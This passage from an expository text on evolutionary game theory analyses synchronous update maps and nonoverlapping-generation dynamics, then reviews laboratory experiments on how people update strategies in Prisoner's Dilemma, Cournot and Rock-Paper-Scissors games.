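where g is the probability that a 2-player copies a 1-player minus the probability of the reverse. This is a map rather than a differential equation. Players react to the old shares, and nobody can correct the movement until it is complete.

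For Hawks and Doves under the Fermi rule, g is tanh((1 − 4x)/2K). Near the rest point of 25 per cent Hawks, each generation multiplies a small deviation by 1 − 0.375/K. If this factor is negative, the population overshoots the rest point. If it is below −1, the deviation also grows.

| Noise, K | Factor per generation | What happens to the share of Hawks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | Approaches 25% smoothly |
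| 0.25 | −0.5 | Overshoots, then settles at 25% |
| 0.15 | −1.5 | Alternates between about 19% and 29% |
| 0.1 | −2.75 | Keeps moving irregularly |

When all players update at once and K = 0.1, a population that starts at 10 per cent Hawks goes to 19, 32, 13, 24, 28, 17 and 30 per cent over the next seven steps. With one-at-a-time updates, it would settle at 25 per cent for every K in the table. If only a tenth of the players revise in each step, the rest point is unstable only when K is below about 0.019.

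Proportional imitation with average payoffs never overshoots here. Its copying probability is linear in x and cannot exceed 1, so g is never steep enough. With the largest possible constant, 1/3, the factor is 0.75. The lattice results are consistent with this, since the timing of updates mattered there under imitate the best but not under proportional imitation.

### Generations that do not overlap

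Annual plants and periodical cicadas replace a whole generation at once. Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2021), in *Replicator equations induced by microscopic processes in nonoverlapping population playing bimatrix games*, derive maps for such species from the Wright–Fisher process. Each of the N members of the new generation independently has a parent of strategy 1 with probability p, so strategy 1's share of the new generation has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N. As N grows, the variance goes to zero and the share approaches p.

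The map depends on how p depends on fitness. If parents reproduce in proportion to fitness, then

x(t + 1) = x·f_1/f̄,

which is a discrete version of the adjusted replicator equation. If p instead equals x plus a term proportional to x(1 − x)(f_1 − f_2), the result is a discrete version of the standard one. Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty point out that the standard version can produce periodic and chaotic orbits even in games with two strategies. In a single population, this requires steps larger than players could produce by each meeting one other and copying her with a probability linear in average payoffs.

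With two populations, no large steps are necessary to change the outcome. In the matching-pennies version of the Battle of the Sexes, an infinite population following the Moran process spirals inward to an even mixture. Suppose males and females have the same fitnesses as before, but each generation replaces the last all at once. Let r = s/(1 − s), v = 2y − 1 and z = 2x − 1, where x is the share of faithful males and y the share of coy females. The product Q = x(1 − x)·y(1 − y), which is largest at the even mixture, then changes by the factor

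(1 − r²v²)(1 − r²z²)/(1 − r²v²z²)²

per generation. For s below 1/2, this is less than 1 whenever both sexes still use both strategies and the mixture is not exactly even. With s = 0.3, 80 per cent faithful males and 70 per cent coy females, Q falls by 7 per cent in one generation, whereas under the Moran process it initially grows at 4 per cent per unit of time. The population therefore spirals outward, however large it is.

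## Which update rules do people follow in experiments?

Whether a lattice helps cooperation depends on the rule its players follow, so it matters which rule people use. Several research groups have replaced the simulated players with people and recorded their choices. People respond to what others earn, most clearly when they know little about the game. But they also change strategy for no visible reason far more often than most models assume, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they often seem to react to their neighbours' choices rather than their neighbours' earnings.

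### Estimating a rule from choices

To estimate a rule, experimenters let people play the same game for many rounds. They record each player's payoff, the payoffs she saw and her next choice in every round, and group the decisions by payoff difference. If 40 out of 100 players who saw someone earn 2 more than they did switched to that person's strategy, the copying probability at a difference of 2 is about 0.4. Experimenters fit a curve to these probabilities to estimate the rule's parameters, such as the noise K in the Fermi rule.

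| Rule | Chance of switching as the other player's lead grows |
|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | Zero while the other earns less, then a rising straight line |
| Linear pairwise comparison | A straight line through one half |
| Fermi rule | An S-curve through one half |
| Imitate if better | A step from 0 to 1 |
| Imitate the best | A step that depends only on who has the highest payoff in view |
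| Best response | Depends on what the others chose, not on what they earned |

These shapes are hard to tell apart in real data. With a large K, the Fermi curve is nearly straight over the payoffs that occur in an experiment, and a step blurred by players' mistakes is also an S-curve. Experiments are therefore better for testing whether payoffs matter than for choosing between formulas.

Imitation of the best earner is hard to detect when there are only two strategies, because players often match the best earner's choice by accident. Suppose 75 per cent of all choices are defections and the best earner nearby is a defector 90 per cent of the time. Players who ignored their neighbours would still match the best earner in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 per cent of cases. Habit has a similar effect, because someone who always defects looks like someone who imitates defectors.

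Another rival explanation is conditional cooperation, which means cooperating when enough others do. A cooperator among defectors earns less than they do. If she then defects, she may be copying their success, or she may be unwilling to cooperate with people who don't. Finally, players who sometimes choose at random flatten the fitted curve, so the estimated K is larger than the K for decisions in which they do compare payoffs.

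### A shallow curve and a lot of exploration

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, divided 400 students into 25 groups of 16. Each group occupied a virtual 4 × 4 lattice whose edges joined up, so everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, every student chose either to cooperate with all four neighbours or to defect against all four. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each from their interaction, and two defectors earned 10 cents each. A defector earned 40 cents from a cooperator, who got nothing. After each round, the students saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other ten they changed every round.

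Traulsen and colleagues fitted the Fermi rule to 4,315 decisions from the groups with fixed neighbours, in which the player had at least one neighbour using the other strategy. They compared the player with the best earner among the neighbours using that strategy. With payoffs in euros, they found 1/K = 1.20 ± 0.25, so K is about 0.83. A player would copy a neighbour who earned 40 cents more with probability 0.62, and one who earned a euro more with probability 0.77. This response is weak, given that nobody could earn more than 1.60 euros in a round.

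Cooperators were also more likely than defectors to switch when payoffs were equal. Traulsen and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each group and estimated the chance of switching at equal payoffs as 0.53 for cooperators and 0.31 for defectors. Such a rule depends on a player's current strategy as well as on payoffs. In a well-mixed population, it would make defection spread even if both strategies earned the same, which none of the imitation rules considered so far would do.

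In another 1,445 decisions, all four neighbours had made the same choice as the player, so she had no different choice to copy. Cooperators still switched in 28 per cent of only 45 decisions, and defectors in 25 per cent of 1,400. Traulsen and colleagues treat these switches as exploration, the equivalent of mutation, and note that models typically assume much less of it.

At the start, 62 per cent of choices agreed with "imitate the best", and the share that did not agree then shrank by about 4 per cent per round. Some of this agreement is chance, since a random choice between two strategies agrees with the rule half the time. Traulsen and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which 76 per cent of choices are random at first and about 30 per cent still are by the last round. Simulations of this mixture reproduced the decline in cooperation and, like the experiment, showed hardly any difference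 between fixed and changing neighbours. In both treatments, about 70 per cent of the students cooperated at the start.

Helbing and Yu (2010) conclude in their commentary on the experiment, *The Future of Social Experimenting*, that exploration prevents neighbourhoods from supporting cooperation "over experimentally accessible time spans". That leaves open whether clusters of cooperators would form in a much longer game.

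### Imitation or coincidence?

Because a group of 16 might be too small for clusters to form, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, put 169 volunteers in Madrid on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each, as in Nowak and May's simulations. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. The same people played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with neighbours who changed every round, and 58 with a new set of fixed neighbours. Cooperation began above 50 per cent and fell to roughly 20 per cent during the first 47 rounds, about the same level as with changing neighbours. When the researchers simulated "imitate the best" on a lattice of this size, cooperation always ended at zero or close to 100 per cent, far from the level in the experiment.

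More than 70 per cent of the volunteers' choices matched those of the best earner in their neighbourhood. To see how much of this was coincidence, the researchers kept each person's sequence of choices but moved people to random places on the lattice, repeating this a thousand times. Choices matched those of the best earner among the randomly assigned neighbours about as often. In a questionnaire afterwards, nobody mentioned copying the best neighbour.

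The volunteers did respond to their neighbours' choices, but how they responded depended on their own last choice. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. In the last part of the experiment, their chance of cooperating again was above one half when at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Those who had just defected seldom cooperated, and did so slightly less often when more neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call this behaviour moody conditional cooperation.

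It also suggests that the exploration in the earlier experiment, which looks like mutation, may be at least partly deliberate. When a defector surrounded by other defectors suddenly cooperates, they may be trying to restart cooperation, as many of the Madrid volunteers said they had tried to do.

Not everyone behaved this way. In the first part, 41 of the 169 volunteers always or nearly always defected, and by the last part 69 did. A simulation in which everyone followed the same average rule gave about the right level of cooperation. A simulation with the observed mix of types reproduced how widely people differed in how often they cooperated and how much they earned, which the average rule could not do. This contradicts the assumption, common to the models so far, that everyone uses the same rule.

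Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, applied the reshuffling test to three experiments: the one with 16 students per lattice, the one in Madrid, and one in Zaragoza with 625 people on a 25 × 25 lattice. Between 63 and 76 per cent of choices matched the best earner's, again close to the reshuffled figures. They found no significant evidence for either "imitate the best" or pairwise comparison rules such as Fermi, though they allow that a few players might have imitated the best. They found moody conditional cooperation in all three experiments. The paper's co-authors include Traulsen, Semmann and Milinski, who had fitted the Fermi curve four years earlier.

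Reshuffling is a demanding test for "imitate the best", which builds clusters only when it is nearly free of errors, but it is less informative about a weak tendency to copy success. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, had also reanalysed the choices of the 400 students, and Grujić and Lenaerts later described the evidence for imitation there as borderline.

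Payoffs could also influence behaviour without imitation. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) examines which kind of learning could have produced moody conditional cooperation. Of the dynamics it considers, only one based on reinforcement learning, in which people repeat actions that have earned them good payoffs, makes this behaviour evolutionarily stable. Such players would need to know their own payoffs but not those of others.

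### Hiding the neighbours' payoffs

When players see both their neighbours' choices and payoffs, it is hard to tell which they are reacting to. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, separated the two by hiding the payoffs from some groups. In their experiment, 144 people played 50 rounds on 4 × 4 lattices. Five groups saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs, and the other four saw only the choices.

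Cooperation fell from about 50 to about 30 per cent in both treatments, and the distributions of individual cooperation and earnings did not differ significantly. The treatments differed in when players switched. According to the fitted equation, players who earned the same as their neighbours switched about 29 per cent of the time, whether or not they could see the neighbours' payoffs. When the neighbours earned 10 points more, players who could see this switched 44 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those who could not.

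Players who could not see their neighbours' payoffs also switched more often when their neighbours earned more, though they cannot have been copying success. They were presumably reacting to their neighbours' defection, which lowers a player's own payoff and tends to go with higher payoffs for the neighbours. Their switching rate rose with the neighbours' payoffs about two fifths as steeply as in the full-information treatment, so part of the Fermi curve fitted to the 400 students probably has the same cause.

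Grujić and Lenaerts conclude that people do imitate more successful neighbours, and that a pairwise comparison such as the Fermi rule fits better than earlier studies suggested. They concede that seeing a neighbour earn more might simply provoke a stronger emotional response. Their regression also treats each decision as independent, although the decisions came from only nine groups, so the effect is less certain than the tiny p-values suggest.

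Moody conditional cooperation appeared in both treatments. People were 35 percentage points more likely to cooperate if they had cooperated in the last round, but only about 3 points more likely for each additional cooperating neighbour. Some of the 35-point difference may reflect lasting differences between people rather than mood or habit.

In this game, a cooperator lost 1 point and gave the neighbour 5, so b/c was 5, above the death–birth threshold of k = 4, the number of neighbours. Based on an earlier study, Grujić and Lenaerts expected 45 to 60 per cent cooperation under this condition, but they observed 30 to 40 per cent.

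*Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* also recommends varying what players can see, and suggests recording which information they ask for. An imitator needs to know a neighbour's payoff, but a player who compares her payoff only with her own aspirations does not.

### Whom people copy

The clearest evidence for imitation comes from a game whose players did not know how their choices determined payoffs. In *Imitation*, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005) had 162 people play 60 rounds of a market game with three firms, each choosing one of five output levels. New groups of three formed every round within populations of nine, and each player kept one of three roles throughout. After each round, some players saw the choices and profits of their two competitors, some saw those of players with the same role in other markets, and some saw both.

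As in the earlier Cournot example, copying competitors should drive profits to zero, while copying firms in other markets should lead to the Nash equilibrium, which here gives each firm a profit of 900. The researchers also simulated "imitate the best" with one choice in five made at random.

| Players saw | Long-run prediction | Simulated profit | People's profit, rounds 31–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
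| Same role in other markets | 900 | 855 | 805 |
| Both | 0, 432 or 900 | 591 | 691 |
| Own competitors | 0 | 205 | 605 |

People's profits came in the predicted order, but the gap between the highest and lowest was 200, compared with 650 in the simulation. The highest profit, 805, is weak evidence for any rule, since players choosing uniformly at random among the five outputs would earn about 855. The lowest, 605, is stronger evidence, because information about competitors' profits made people compete harder even though nothing else about the game changed.

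Overall, 58 per cent of choices were consistent with "imitate the best", if keeping the old action counts as consistent. Random choices with the same overall frequencies would have been consistent 35 per cent of the time. About a tenth of the players followed the rule in more than 80 per cent of their decisions. But between 27 and 42 per cent of choices, depending on the treatment, were actions that the player had not seen anyone use in the previous round, which an imitative rule never produces.

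When players changed their action, they were more likely to pick the most successful one if it had earned much more than theirs. Each additional 100 of profit difference raised this chance by 5.5 percentage points for players who saw their competitors and by 2.5 points for those who saw other markets. Given this difference, a player's own profit had little further effect. This is consistent with Schlag's argument for copying in proportion to the payoff difference, but it does not establish that the relationship is linear, because a model with an S-shaped curve gave essentially the same results.

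Whether players changed their action depended more on their own profit than on the best profit they saw. In Helbing's family of copying rules, λ = 0 means that only players' dissatisfaction with their own payoff matters, and λ = 1/2 means that both payoffs have equal weight. The regressions correspond to a λ of about 0.2 for players who saw other markets and 0.4 for the rest. These values are rough because the regressions include switches to actions nobody had used.

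Of the 54 market players who saw their competitors, 39 said that the others' payoffs had influenced them, whereas nobody in Madrid reported copying the best neighbour. This is probably because the Madrid volunteers knew the payoffs of their game and could reason about it, while the market players had little to go on except other people's results.

Imitation may also fade with experience. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, ran a similar market game for much longer, again without telling players how payoffs were determined. Output became highly competitive within 50 rounds. By 100 rounds it was falling, and it eventually fell well below the Nash equilibrium, which benefited all the firms. Models fitted to individual choices suggest that people first imitated the most profitable competitor and later switched to other behaviour. A rule estimated from 25 or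 50 rounds may therefore describe only how beginners behave.

### Cycles in Rock-Paper-Scissors

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the best response and usually the most successful strategy nearby, so best response and imitation often predict the same choice. Their predictions are easier to tell apart in Rock-Paper-Scissors. If a loss lowers the payoff much more than a win raises it, the population approaches the edge of the strategy simplex under the replicator equation and the smaller Shapley triangle under best response. The experiments below mainly compare the movement of whole groups with such predictions.

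*An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues, 2015) varied the reward for winning. According to Cason, Friedman and Hopkins's summary of an earlier version, the experiment had 30 sessions, in each of which eight people all played each other for 100 rounds. A tie paid 0, a loss −1 and a win 0.1, 1 or 3. Each strategy's average share was close to one third. The group's distance from this even mixture was about what random choice would produce, except that it was larger when a win paid only 0.1. That is the case in which both the replicator equation and best response predict instability, so the result supports evolutionary dynamics without favouring either rule. The earlier version reported no cycles, but small ones would have been hard to see, because with eight people choosing at random, each strategy's share has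 a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, reduced this noise by letting players choose mixtures and adjust them at any moment. They ran 11 sessions of eight people, with three-minute periods. A coloured triangle on the screen showed what every possible mixture would earn against the current population. In one treatment, a player's mixture moved gradually towards the point she clicked, taking ten seconds to go from one pure strategy to another.

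With gradual adjustment, the groups often went round about ten times in three minutes. They went round in the opposite direction when the experimenters reversed which strategy beat which. The average shares also moved away from the Nash equilibrium towards the average over the Shapley triangle:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Average over the Shapley triangle | 24% | 31% | 45% |
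| Players, unstable game, instant adjustment | 25% | 32% | 44% |

The cycles stayed well inside the edge and were smaller than the Shapley triangle, which led Cason and colleagues to favour noisy best response, such as logit choice. In a game where theory predicted that cycles would die out, they persisted, though they were smaller. Cason and colleagues attribute this to players moving in steps that are too large. For logit choice with K = 5, the equilibrium of that game is stable only if the population moves less than 30 per cent of the way to its target in each step. The researchers developed this explanation after collecting the data, so it still needs an independent test.

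Cason and colleagues also ran treatments in which everyone chose at the same time, once every nine seconds, and found no clear cycles there in the stable game. They counted cycles by how often the population crossed a single line in each direction. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) argues that this method contained two mathematical mistakes. After correcting them and moving the line through the whole space of mixtures, the comment finds significant cycles in all the simultaneous-choice treatments.

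Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, also found persistent cycles when people played one random opponent per round. They explain the cycles by conditional responses, meaning that a player's next choice depends on the result of her last round, and report that their model fits without any adjustable parameter. Players can respond this way without copying a successful player or knowing what the whole population chose.

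The case for noisy best response over imitation is weaker than the size of the cycles suggests. The screen in Cason and colleagues' experiment showed the payoff of every mixture but only the average choice and payoff of the population, which made best response easy and gave players no individual to copy. Imitators who explore as often as the 400 students did would also not reach the edge, because random choices keep bringing back the rare strategies. A fairer comparison would show some groups the payoff of every mixture and others only the choices and payoffs of individual players.
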